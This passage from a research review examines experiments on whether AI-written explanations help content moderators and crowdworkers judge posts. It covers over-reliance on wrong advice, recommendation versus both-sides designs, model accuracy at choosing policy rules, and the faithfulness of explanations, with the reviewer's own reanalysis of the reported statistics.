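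Schmitt and colleagues conclude that media literacy protects against blind trust, and report that the journalists who scored higher on it lost less accuracy on the articles with wrong ratings. The score is based on participants' ratings of their own skills, such as whether they can identify misinformation. The paper's discussion describes journalists as significantly more media literate, but in its own table they rated themselves slightly lower than crowdworkers did (5.67 compared with 5.73 out of 7). The journalists were much more accurate, so the questionnaire doesn't seem to measure whatever made them better at the task. Similarly, Danry and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a wrong explanation (p = .02). A moderator's confidence may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they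 resist a bad argument.

The 2024 paper, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* almost certainly describe the same people, so they should count as one experiment. *Beyond Transparency* reports 406 participants. Like the 2024 paper, it reports recruiting 600 people and excluding 167, and several test statistics are identical in the two papers. *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* also reports 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists.

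The 2025 paper also found that accuracy varied more from person to person with free-text explanations, among both crowdworkers and journalists. The researchers suspect that free text leaves more room for interpretation. By contrast, *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim, 2023) found that explanations made the judgements of 180 participants more uniform but had only a limited effect on how often they agreed with the software. More uniform judgements aren't necessarily better for a platform, because if explanations lead moderators to make the same mistakes, a second moderator who checks the first one's verdict will catch fewer of them.

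Professional moderators have an advantage over fact-checkers because much of what they need is in the post itself. A fact-checker can't tell whether a claim about Neptune's moons is true just by reading it, but a moderator who rereads the tweet about banning Nazis can see that GPT-3 got it backwards. Moderators who know the policy can also check whether the argument fits the rule. Rereading helps less when a post uses unfamiliar slang or coded language. Snapchat's misleading tags did not reduce professional moderators' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but those tags only marked words and did not argue for a verdict.

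## A single recommendation compared with arguments for and against

People resist an AI's mistakes much better when they see arguments for and against several answers than when they see one recommendation with a reason. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 crowdworkers in Germany, who played ordinary users reporting illegal posts. When the AI was wrong, 46% of participants chose the correct law with a single recommendation, compared with 74% with arguments for and against. But in the study where GPT-3 wrote arguments about tweets, people who saw both sides did no better than people who saw no arguments. Sekwenz and colleagues don't report how accurate people were without help, so it's hard to say whether their results contradict this.

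### The reporting task

The Digital Services Act lets users notify a platform of illegal content but requires them to explain why they think it is illegal. Facebook's form for Germany lists 22 legal provisions, including incitement to hatred and forgery of data, as well as "something else". Few users know exactly how these provisions differ.

The experiment used a form modelled on Facebook's. Each participant went through a feed of 12 posts, 10 of them harmless. The other two were variations on the same offence, such as "Refugees don't belong here — they're an infestation" and a similar post about foreigners. The four offences were showing a banned symbol, calling for a crime, inciting hatred and selling drugs. The researchers took them from German court cases, had ChatGPT turn them into fictional posts, and checked the results themselves.

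One group of 150 people filled in the form without help. For a second group, the form highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The third group saw no highlighted provision but could read arguments for and against the candidate provisions. This last design follows a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. In the usual approach, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend", the system picks an answer and gives reasons for it. Miller expects people to fixate less on one answer if the system presents the evidence and leaves the choice to them.

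After choosing a provision, participants marked which legal elements the post met, wrote down their reasons and proposed an action, such as removing the post or warning its author. They earned £1.60, plus up to £2 for correct choices and good reasons.

The researchers prepared all the AI's advice in advance. It was right for one of the two illegal posts and wrong for the other, in varying order. This made the AI much less accurate than the simulated model in the Snapchat experiment, which gave a wrong explanation for one post in five.

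### Near misses, overbroad provisions and irrelevant ones

Each participant with AI help saw one of three kinds of error. The table gives an example of each for all four offences.

| Post | Correct provision | Near miss | Overbroad | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners are "parasites" who "should be driven out" | Incitement to hatred (§ 130) | Incitement to crime (§ 111) | Defamation of religions (§ 166) | Violating privacy with photographs (§ 201a) |
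| A call to burn down offices | Incitement to crime (§ 111) | Banned symbols (§ 86a) | Incitement to hatred (§ 130) | Defamation (§ 186–188) |
| A flag with a banned emblem | Banned symbols (§ 86a) | Banned propaganda (§ 86) | Incitement to hatred (§ 130) | Child pornography (§ 184b) |
| An offer of prescription drugs | "Something else" | Forgery of data (§ 269) | Violating privacy with photographs (§ 201a) | Child pornography (§ 184b) |

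In the first row, the near miss is plausible because "should be driven out" could be a call to commit a crime. The overbroad suggestion applies a law about insulting religions too broadly, to an attack on foreigners. The irrelevant suggestion is about photographs, which the post doesn't contain.

Some of the other examples are debatable. It isn't obvious why a law on banned symbols counts as a near miss for a call to arson, or why forging data is close to selling drugs. Any comparison between the three kinds of error therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted them.

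All the posts with wrong advice were illegal, so the AI's verdict was always right even when its reasons were wrong. The experiment also can't show whether either kind of help leads people to report harmless posts, because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded participants who did that, along with those who had technical problems (39 of 489 people in total).

### Accuracy and time

| | Single recommendation | Both sides |
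|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

With a single recommendation, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points when the AI was wrong. With both sides, it fell by only eight.

The 28-point advantage of showing both sides when the AI was wrong is too large to be chance (95% confidence interval about 17 to 39 points). Sekwenz and colleagues also describe it as a roughly tenfold increase in the odds of a correct answer, but that figure applies only to near misses. Over all three kinds of error, 69 people were right and 81 wrong with a single recommendation, compared with 111 right and 39 wrong with both sides. The odds rose from 0.85 to 2.85, a factor of 3.3.

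When the AI was right, accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the single recommendation than with arguments for and against. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Sekwenz and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which the Snapchat study lacked. That test could not rule out a difference of more than five points. The data are compatible with arguments for and against lowering accuracy by 13 points or raising it by three. A platform whose AI is nearly always right might therefore lose accuracy by switching to arguments for and against.

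People probably also take longer when shown arguments for and against than when shown a single recommendation, though the evidence is weak. Their median time was 32 seconds (16%) longer. In the main analysis, this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .064). A second test found it significant (p = .0498), but only because the test was one-sided. Sekwenz and colleagues give times only for posts where the AI was right, so we don't know whether people slowed down when its advice seemed wrong.

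Participants needed over three minutes per post because they had to choose among many unfamiliar laws. Professional moderators would be much faster, but the extra 32 seconds is nearly twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole post. A platform would therefore have to make the arguments very short or show them only on some posts.

It is also unclear why showing arguments for and against worked. When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments and played down its competitors, so this version still pushed people towards the mistake, though less openly. That makes the 74% more impressive. However, many of the other provisions had only weak arguments or placeholder text, which may have helped participants narrow down the list.

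The single recommendation highlights an answer on the form, while the other design highlights nothing and adds arguments for and against. People may have done better with the second design just because nothing was highlighted, with the arguments themselves contributing little.

### Why near misses did the most harm

Sekwenz and colleagues show accuracy for each kind of error only in a chart, but we can estimate it from their odds ratios and group sizes.

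| The AI's error | Single recommendation | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad provision | 44% | 77% |
| Irrelevant provision | 75% | 69% |

When participants saw a single recommendation, more than three quarters chose the wrong provision if the recommendation was a near miss, compared with a quarter if it was irrelevant. They seem to have checked whether the recommendation was plausible, which is enough to reject a law about photographs but not a closely related offence. When participants saw arguments for and against, the kind of error made little difference.

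When the suggested provision was irrelevant, showing arguments for and against had no sign of a benefit over a single recommendation, although the paper reports an advantage for every kind of error. For near misses, showing both sides multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 10.96. The effect for irrelevant provisions was only 0.07 times as large, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.77 (10.96 × 0.07), meaning that people who saw both sides did slightly worse. With only 94 people in this comparison, the six-point difference in the table could easily be chance. A separate analysis of how far people's answers were from the correct provision also found practically no difference for irrelevant suggestions.

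Better models presumably make fewer absurd mistakes. If most of their remaining errors are near misses, people will catch a smaller share of them, even though there are fewer errors overall. Experiments with obviously wrong advice, such as highlights on random words, may also underestimate over-reliance, because near misses are harder to spot.

### The missing results without AI

Sekwenz and colleagues had one group report posts without help, but they give neither its accuracy nor its time, even in the appendix. They use this group only to compare the quality of people's written reasons, so we can't tell whether either design makes reporting faster or more accurate than no AI at all. In the abstract, they write that a single recommendation enables "faster decisions" when the AI is right. They mean faster than with arguments for and against, though the phrase could easily be read as faster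 than without help.

With irrelevant suggestions, 75% of people still chose correctly. If they simply ignored those suggestions, people without help would be about as accurate. Compared with this rough baseline, a correct single recommendation would add about 12 points to accuracy, and a near miss would subtract about 50. Showing arguments for and against would add about seven points when the AI was right and make no difference when it was wrong. On this guess, showing both sides mostly prevents the harm that a single recommendation can do, which a platform could also prevent by not showing a recommendation.

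I wouldn't put much weight on the guess, which rests on 44 people.

The study's design may also have inflated accuracy. Because the two illegal posts were variations on one offence, about half of the participants had already seen correct advice on a nearly identical post before the AI made its mistake. Someone who remembered that advice could repeat the answer without noticing the mistake. Sekwenz and colleagues don't report whether accuracy depended on the order of the posts. Moderators also see runs of similar posts at work, but they might do worse with either format when an offence is new to them.

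### Written reasons, over-removal and misrouting

Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote. Two trained raters scored the reasons from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coverage of the legal elements, accuracy and proportionality, depth of reasoning, and overall quality. Average scores with arguments for and against and with a single recommendation differed by less than 0.1 points on every criterion.

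According to the abstract, a single recommendation "can degrade" people's reasons compared with reporting without help, but the detailed results do not support this claim. People without help scored slightly lower than those with a single recommendation on all four criteria, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, and none of these differences was significant. Given the confidence intervals, the recommendation could have lowered scores by at most 0.2 points.

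Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the form itself helped all participants, since they had to go through the legal elements and cite evidence. The bonus for giving good reasons may have had a similar effect.

People's reasons were also no worse when the AI had given wrong advice, even though many more people then chose the wrong provision. A well-written reason is therefore poor evidence that the choice is correct, so a platform might not catch over-reliance by asking its moderators to justify their verdicts.

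The researchers also expected that showing arguments for and against would reduce excessive removals after an overbroad suggestion. But 91.7% of participants who saw both sides chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single recommendation (p = .149). The researchers counted all of these actions as over-removal. Removing the posts was often reasonable, though, because they were illegal, so a higher rate isn't clearly a worse result.

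The misrouting measure has a similar problem. When the suggestion was irrelevant, Sekwenz and colleagues counted a report as misrouted unless the participant marked the case as out of scope. By this measure, 95.5% of participants shown a single recommendation misrouted the report, as did everyone shown arguments for and against. Yet about 70% of the participants counted as misrouting had chosen the correct provision. Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects a limitation of the measure or the form. The result therefore can't show whether presenting arguments for and against helps reports reach the right team.

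### Asking for a first judgement

Another method meant to discourage over-reliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A direct test found that this had the opposite effect, although it had seemed likely to have helped the journalists and crowdworkers who rated news articles this way notice wrong ratings.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 crowdworkers to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. About half saw the advice immediately, while the others first had to give their own prediction. Some people in each group also saw which three facts about the student had supposedly mattered most.

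In their abstract, Spillner and colleagues report no evidence that a first judgement reduces over-reliance, but in their detailed results, people who judged first accepted wrong advice significantly more often (p = .001). Their odds of accepting it were about 58% higher (coefficient 0.46). For example, if half of the people who saw the advice immediately had accepted it, about 61% of those who judged first would have. The explanations made no significant difference to over-reliance.

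People who judged first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's, so the advice seems to have helped, but this doesn't show that judging first helped. Judging first also added an average of 2.6 minutes to the whole study, or about ten seconds per student.

Spillner and colleagues think people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's view. Alternatively, the AI may sometimes have repeated a mistake people had just made, which would have made them surer of it. With only four wrong predictions, the result may also depend on those particular students.

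Earlier studies that Spillner and colleagues review were more favourable. In one, making a first judgement reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. In another, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they judged an image first. Radiologists are closer to professional moderators than crowdworkers are, because they were trained for the task. But agreeing less often is an improvement only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong.

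Second opinions have the same drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that adding one usually made people accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice. Over-reliance did not fall significantly when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI model that mostly agreed with the first. A platform that checks one language model with a similar one may therefore do little to protect its moderators from wrong advice, because the two models will often make the same mistakes.

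Sekwenz and Spillner suggest using the slower designs selectively, for instance when the model's confidence is low. This could work well for near misses if the model's confidence is split between two rules. But many posts reach moderators because software couldn't classify them confidently, so a platform might use the slower design on much of the queue.

### Setting rules for when to trust the model

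People can also decide in advance which of a model's predictions to trust, instead of checking each one. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with 240 crowdworkers and a model that detects toxic comments.

Participants searched for a keyword, such as "idiot", and read comments containing it, along with the model's verdicts. If the model seemed reliable on those comments, they added the keyword to their list of rules. The platform would then act on the model's verdict only when the model classified a comment as toxic and the comment contained one of the listed keywords. All other comments could go to a moderator or another model.

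Suppose the model flags 100 comments and 60 of them are toxic, so its precision is 60%. Thirty of the flagged comments contain "idiot", and 27 of those are toxic. If the platform acts only on these 30, precision rises to 90%, but someone still has to find the other 33 toxic comments.

The crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise. Half of the participants worked with comments similar to the model's training data, and their rules combined with the model did better than the model alone or keyword rules that flagged every matching comment. The other half worked with Reddit comments, which differed more from the training data. Their rules still improved on the model alone, but keyword rules without a model did at least as well.

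Participants who saw highlights in each comment and a list of the words that most often influenced the model found more rules per minute than those who saw only its predictions (p = .031). They also chose many more of the listed words as rules, so they may have been copying the model's suggestions. Lai and colleagues want future tools to encourage people to check such rules more carefully. Relying too much on the model could do more damage here than in ordinary moderation, because one bad rule affects every comment that matches it.

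Most of the rules were swear words and slurs. A post like "immigrants are parasites" contains neither, so it would still go to a moderator, who would have to judge it with or without an explanation. Moderators know their own community's language and might write better rules than crowdworkers did in about ten minutes, but Lai and colleagues didn't test the rules with moderators. The researchers once let a version of their model without such rules report comments on a Reddit forum. It flagged so many harmless comments that the forum's moderators asked them to shut it down.

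## How accurate explanations written by models are

In the tests closest to a moderator's job, recent models gave both the right verdict and the right rule for only slightly more than half of the posts, compared with 80% for the simulated model at Snapchat. Recent models probably do even worse on the posts that software leaves for people.

### How the tagging model reaches a verdict

The tags in the Snapchat experiment came from human annotators, but a model can also produce them. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* describes how the model works in three steps.

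1. BART, a small language model, reads the post and lists the parts of a rule that it contains. For "immigrants are parasites", the list should be a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison, each followed by a blank.
2. The model reads the post again together with this list and fills in the blanks with words from the post.
3. A fixed formula applies PLEAD's rules to the tags to reach a verdict.

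The verdict follows from the tags, so the two can't contradict each other. During training, the researchers penalized lists that led to the wrong rule, which raised the F1 score of the verdicts from 69% to 75%. That is still below the roughly 80% of an ordinary classifier that gives no explanation.

The researchers also checked the model's output on 50 posts by hand. When a post mentioned several groups, the model often attached the insult to the wrong one. It sometimes added words that weren't in the post, such as "apes" for a post about keeping foxes away from pets, which the researchers attribute to stereotypes in the dataset. Software could catch added words by comparing the output with the post, but not a wrong choice among the post's own words.

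The model also performed poorly on posts that condemn hate speech. People often reject a hateful remark by insulting whoever made it, and the model tagged that insult as a derogatory opinion.

### What the 52.96% measures

The model's F1 score of 52.96% does not mean that 53% of its explanations were right. The score breaks each explanation into pieces and counts how many match the annotators' version:

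F1 = 2 × matching pieces ÷ (pieces in the model's version + pieces in the annotators' version)

In a simplified form, the explanation of "immigrants are parasites" has six pieces, three for the parts that are present and three for the words that fill them. If the model tags "parasites" instead of "are parasites", an error no moderator would mind, five pieces match and the F1 score is 83%. In a longer post that also mentions a second group, the model might tag that group as the target and protected characteristic. Four pieces would still match, for a score of 67%, even though the explanation would name the wrong group.

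A stricter measure counts an explanation as correct only if every piece matches, and 13.88% of explanations passed. This measure is too harsh, because different words can be equally good evidence. When annotators marked derogatory opinions in hateful posts, their choices overlapped by 46% on average, yet an expert who reviewed half of the annotations approved 93.5% of them. On harmless posts, one crowdworker's tags exactly matched the others' 22% of the time, compared with 14% for the model.

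More than 14% of the model's explanations must have been right, but the share can't be higher than the share of posts for which the model identified the right rule. The model's F1 score for identifying the rule was 57%. If the actual share is close to that, fewer than six in ten explanations were right, even if all the tagged words were sensible.

### Tags and rules from newer models

Newer models also find hateful words much more easily when the hate is explicit. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, after further training on Persian tweets. On tweets that people had labelled hateful, its tags had an F1 score of 58% for explicit hate and 14% for implicit hate. With explicit hate, it usually found the right passage but marked too many or too few words. With implicit hate, it failed to locate anything useful about 80% of the time. Better models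 may not solve this completely, because the hateful meaning often depends on an event or person outside the tweet rather than on any particular word.

*From Triage to Impact* (2026), another Persian benchmark, found a similar pattern when language models had to quote evidence from posts. Their quotes came closest to the ones people chose for the tactic of the attack, less close for its target, and least close for the moral values involved. Models can also miss insults that depend on culture. In a Hindi example from *X-MuTeST* (2026), a human annotator marked the words for "dog" and "to bark", but language models marked the first and not the second.

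A generic explanation needs only the right rule, but models often get that wrong too. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. For each of 3,302 sentences, Jev had to choose one of Facebook's 41 hate speech rules or "no rules broken". It saw the rules and five similar sentences with their correct labels.

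Jev flagged 96.5% of the violating sentences but identified the right rule for only 54.3%, so it correctly flagged about 42% of them for the wrong reason. Across all sentences, including harmless ones, its verdict was right 77% of the time, and its verdict and rule were both right 52% of the time. Without the five similar sentences, it identified the right rule for only 28% of violations.

Some of these mistakes may be minor, since 41 rules on hate speech are bound to resemble each other. But when people had to choose which German law applied to an illegal post, wrong answers that resembled the right one misled them the most.

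Reddit communities write their own rules, which makes the task harder. Mazzoni and Failla quote published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a test in which half of the comments broke a rule. The model got both the verdict and the rule right 55% of the time when it saw only the comment, and at best 57.7% with more context, compared with 50% for a program that approved every comment.

Models are also weak at judging exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the policies of several platforms into 93 conditions and asked models which ones a post with an image met. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 69%, compared with 91% for two trained experts. It scored 83% on conditions about what the post shows, but only 67% on conditions about its purpose, such as whether someone shared a violent picture to condemn the violence. GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model helped decide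 which labels the experts should review, which may have favoured Claude slightly. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may already understate what is possible.

### How researchers judged written reasons

There is much less evidence on whether models' written reasons are correct. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected the kind of explanation a moderator might want. After a model gave its verdict on a Bluesky post, they asked it to justify the verdict in two or three sentences and quote the policy word for word.

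They did not measure what share of these explanations was right. Two of the authors judged only posts on which two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, had disagreed. For each post, they chose which model made the better decision and which gave better support from the policy, with "both" and "neither" also allowed as answers. They preferred Gemma 4's support in 51% of cases.

The two authors often disagreed. Their agreement on the policy support had a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one post was a crude insult aimed at Christ and the reader, which Gemma 4 labelled as intolerance and Qwen3.5 labelled as rude. One author found both answers equally good, while the other preferred Gemma 4's. If two people who know the policy well can't agree on which explanation is better, a single figure for the accuracy of explanations would be hard to interpret.

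Gemma 4 left 50% of the policy's 177 rules unquoted, and Qwen3.5 left 47% unquoted. This may be harmless, since the policy also covers topics, such as scams and copyright, that were outside the sample's nine categories.

Gemini 3.5, the best model, had a precision of 55% on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. If it had written an explanation for every post it flagged, nearly half of the explanations would have argued for the wrong verdict. The estimate is rough because only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, and the researchers, rather than professional moderators, decided which posts were harmful.

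Other evaluations measure people's opinions of explanations, which are easier to measure. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), people rated models' explanations of why posts had been censored in five countries. They rated fluency, helpfulness and their own preference, and most preferred the explanations from Aya-23, an open model, to those from GPT-4o mini. But people's ratings of GPT-3's arguments had already turned out to be a poor guide to the arguments' effect.

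*HateXScore* (2026) automates part of the evaluation by checking whether an explanation states a conclusion, quotes the post faithfully, identifies the targeted group and is consistent. It then averages the four scores. The paper describes all four criteria as necessary, but averaging means that an explanation that names the wrong group can still score 75%.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what produced the verdict. A model might flag "immigrants are parasites" because it flags every mention of immigrants, but explain that the post dehumanises people. That explanation would be correct but unfaithful. If the model also flagged a counterfactual rewrite such as "immigrants are neighbours", that would reveal the mismatch.

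The unfaithful explanation may not matter to a moderator who only wants to judge this one post, since the reason it gives is good. But it hides the model's unreliability on posts about immigrants, which a faithful explanation would have shown.

The tagging model's explanations are faithful in one sense, because the formula computes the verdict from the tags, but they don't show why the model tagged those words. Language models often give a verdict first and a reason afterwards, as in Majumdar and colleagues' study, so the reason may only be a justification for the verdict already written.

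*MoMoE* (2025) combines both kinds of explanation in one summary for Reddit moderators. The summary shows how many of five specialised models voted to remove a comment and how confident the system was, which are facts about the decision. It also lists words from the comment that a language model picked when asked which ones "likely led" to the result. A moderator would have trouble telling that this list is a guess.

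Models' explanations can be especially uninformative when they wrongly flag a comment. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. For the comment "Can you read?", the model answered that the writer probably wanted to belittle someone's understanding or intelligence. Such a reason fits almost any short comment, and a moderator can't check it against the text. The researchers give examples but did not count how often this happened. Their prompt also told the model to explain why the comment was toxic, which left no natural way for the answer to correct the mistake.

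In the same study, about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words, so there would have been no obvious words to highlight. Adding a cue about a topic to a comment also changed how often models flagged it. Topics therefore seem to influence verdicts, although the models didn't mention them in their stock reasons.

With older classifiers, highlights can show that a comment was flagged for a bad reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained one of these classifiers on comments from news websites. It was 94% accurate, but only because most comments were harmless, and approving every comment would have been 92% accurate. Its precision and recall on toxic comments were both about 62%. When the researchers used a saliency method to score the words in false alarms, a single swear word or political term sometimes scored highest, which suggests that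 the classifier had ignored the context.

A second saliency method spread the scores over many more words, so what a moderator learns depends partly on the method. The researchers examined a few examples and did not measure how often either method revealed a mistake.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a classifier relies on good reasons. For the 2022 tagging paper, researchers trained the same ordinary classifier five times with different random starting points. Two of the versions had identical F1 scores of 80.74%, but on a separate test with positive sentences about groups such as women or gay people, one classified 63% correctly and the other only 23%.

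### The posts that software leaves for people

Average accuracy is also misleading because of which posts reach human reviewers. In the systems that Kath and colleagues describe, small, fast models decide most cases, while language models handle the unclear ones and write explanations for reviewers. Reviewers therefore see more of the hard posts, where explanations are likely to be worse than average.

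Jev was much less accurate on Bluesky posts when its confidence was below 0.8. Mazzoni and Failla report that it was right on 86.7% of all Bluesky posts, and on 94.3% of the 71.9% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8. These figures imply that it was right on about 67% of the rest, since (86.7 − 0.719 × 94.3) ÷ 0.281 ≈ 67.

| Task | All posts | Confident posts (share of all posts) | The rest |
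|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, Bluesky | 86.7% | 94.3% (72%) | 67% |
| Offensive or not, tweets | 73.5% | 85.5% (55%) | 59% |
| Exact Reddit rule or none | 53.6% | 67.6% (41%) | 44% |
| Exact Facebook hate speech rule or none | 51.0% | 75.8% (36%) | 37% |

In the last row, an answer counted as correct only if both the verdict and the rule were right. This version of the test showed Jev similar sentences with code names in place of the rules. If a platform let software settle the confident cases and showed moderators Jev's choice of rule on the rest, the moderators would see a wrong answer almost two thirds of the time.

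The true difference may be somewhat smaller. People also disagree more about hard posts, so some of the model's apparent mistakes on those posts may be errors in the labels. Moderators get some easy posts too, for example on appeal.

These figures cover verdicts and rules, not written reasons. The Persian tagging scores fell from 58% for explicit hate to 14% for implicit hate, which is more direct evidence that explanations get worse on hard posts.

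The selection problem also depends on whether the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. Laya, an open model of the same type as Jev, was 66% accurate on the Bluesky posts overall and 63% accurate on those it was confident about. Selecting posts by Laya's confidence wouldn't make the explanations moderators see any worse, but it also wouldn't help the platform decide which posts to automate.

### Predicting when a model is wrong

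A platform can do better by combining several signs of uncertainty. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, told language models to answer with one of four digits, meaning "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this". They recorded the probability of each digit and asked the models how confident they were. They then trained a much simpler model on past cases to predict from these signals whether the verdict was right. If the predicted chance of a correct verdict was too low, the post went to a person.

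On text posts, this predicted errors better than any single signal for all seven language models tested. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which was right on 750 of 900 test cases. The paper doesn't report the figures in the last two columns, but they can be calculated from its other scores and the 150 errors in the test set.

| Signal | Cases sent to people | Model right on those | Model right on the rest |
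|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two likeliest answers | 331 | 65% | 94% |
| All signals combined | 148 | 29% | 94% |

The combined method is better because it sends less than half as many cases to people, and the verdicts that software issues without human review are just as accurate. But GPT-4o mini was wrong on 71% of the cases sent to people. Some of these errors may have been answers like "not enough evidence", which wouldn't mislead anyone. For most of the others, an explanation of the model's verdict would argue for the wrong side. Better error prediction makes the selection problem worse, because a perfect method would send people only the cases that the model gets wrong.

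The financial benefit is smaller than the paper suggests. Bachar and colleagues report that combining the signals reduced costs from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for always trusting the model. But their formula subtracts the cost of every mistake that reviewers catch, even though the total already excludes those mistakes. At the paper's approximate prices, the 45 missed mistakes and 148 reviews cost about $118.

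On videos, the combined method was better than the best single signal at separating right verdicts from wrong ones for only three of nine models. The researchers chose how many errors each test set contained, so the share of posts sent to people could be quite different on a real platform.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues used direct answers for their main results. A reason written before the verdict may influence it, and so be a more faithful explanation, but the platform may find it harder to tell when the model is wrong.

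Models are also poor at recognising when they need more context. In Lu and colleagues' test, some posts were impossible to judge without knowing their audience or purpose. The best model had an F1 score of 64.5% at identifying these posts, compared with 89% for the experts. GPT-5.4 scored 52%, and giving it the policy's conditions and how they relate lowered its score by about four points. Such a model may write an explanation that confidently applies a rule to a post when more context is needed to judge it.

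The length of a model's reasoning might be another sign of difficulty. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented posts and asked which one was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, so they couldn't use it to choose between them. Six reasoning models wrote 51% to 306% more before answering the same questions.

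When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of slurs they contained, the groups' average human times and average reasoning lengths had correlations of .85 to .93. For individual decisions, the correlation was only .15 to .19, so reasoning length accounted for at most 4% of the variation in people's times. A platform could use reasoning length to find types of posts that take moderators longer, but not to predict how long a particular post will take. The platform also couldn't use it to identify wrong verdicts, because the task had no correct answers.

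## When explanations save time and when they mislead

Whether an explanation saves time seems to depend mostly on how hard it is to check and how often it is wrong. The tags that saved Snapchat's moderators 1.34 seconds per post were right 80% of the time. If they were right about half the time, a rough calculation suggests they would save less than a second and might slow moderators down. No experiment has tested this directly, because none measured professional moderators' speed at two levels of reliability.

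The closest test, *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations that two of the researchers wrote ("gold" explanations) with free-text ones from GPT-3.5. It divided 454 crowdworkers into groups that all judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were harmful in a way that people often miss, and ten looked offensive but were harmless. Participants chose one of four verdicts, from allowing the post to blocking it.

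Crowdworkers judged posts correctly 61.8% of the time without an explanation and 66.5% of the time with gold explanations. With GPT-3.5's explanations, their accuracy was still 61.8%. GPT-3.5 judged 25 of the 30 posts correctly, and four of its five mistakes were on the subtly harmful ones. One of those posts joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 described it as harmless and missed the suggestion of incest. Of the crowdworkers who read that explanation, 40% judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who read none.

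The five wrong explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of the 25 right ones. In that case, explanations for posts like these would need to be right more than about 83% of the time to improve accuracy. But GPT-3.5's right explanations may also have been less helpful than the researchers' own.

### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments, including two on fact-checking and news. Changes are relative to judging without help unless the table says otherwise.

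| Experiment | Participants | Task | Explanation | Reliability | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professional moderators | Hate speech | Generic | At least 80% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Calabrese and colleagues | The same 25 | Hate speech | Structured | 80% | −1.34 s (7.4%) | No significant change |
| Thomas and colleagues | Professional moderators, number not given | User reports under 20+ policies | Highlighted keywords | Not reported | No significant change | Recall +9 points, precision +11 |
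| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowdworkers | Hate speech | Structured (intent tags) | Not reported | +6.3 s | +12 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers in four groups | Toxic posts | Free text, gold | 100% | About +4 s | +4.7 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same 454 | Toxic posts | Free text, GPT-3.5 | 83% | About +4 s | No change |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | Hateful tweets | Free text for one verdict | 50% by design | Not reported | Wrong arguments moved ratings by up to half a point |
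| Covid-19 tweets | 283 crowdworkers | Anti-Asian hate | Highlights or rewrites, added to a verdict | Not reported | Slower | No significant change |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 300 crowdworkers acting as users | Reporting illegal posts | Both sides, compared with one recommendation | 50% by design | +32 s (borderline) | +28 points when the AI was wrong |
| Si and colleagues | 80 crowdworkers | Fact-checking | Free text | 78% | 1.5 minutes faster than reading sources | +15 points |
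| News articles | 406 crowdworkers | Rating truthfulness | Ratings, some with explanations | 75% | Not reported | +9 points |
| News articles | 27 journalists | Rating truthfulness | Ratings, some with explanations | 75% | Not reported | +1 point |

Professional moderators were the only people who judged posts faster with an explanation than without one. Explanations slowed crowdworkers down in all three experiments that timed them both with and without explanations. Training is an obvious possible reason for the difference, but the posts or the screens could also account for it, because no experiment gave both groups the same explanations of the same posts.

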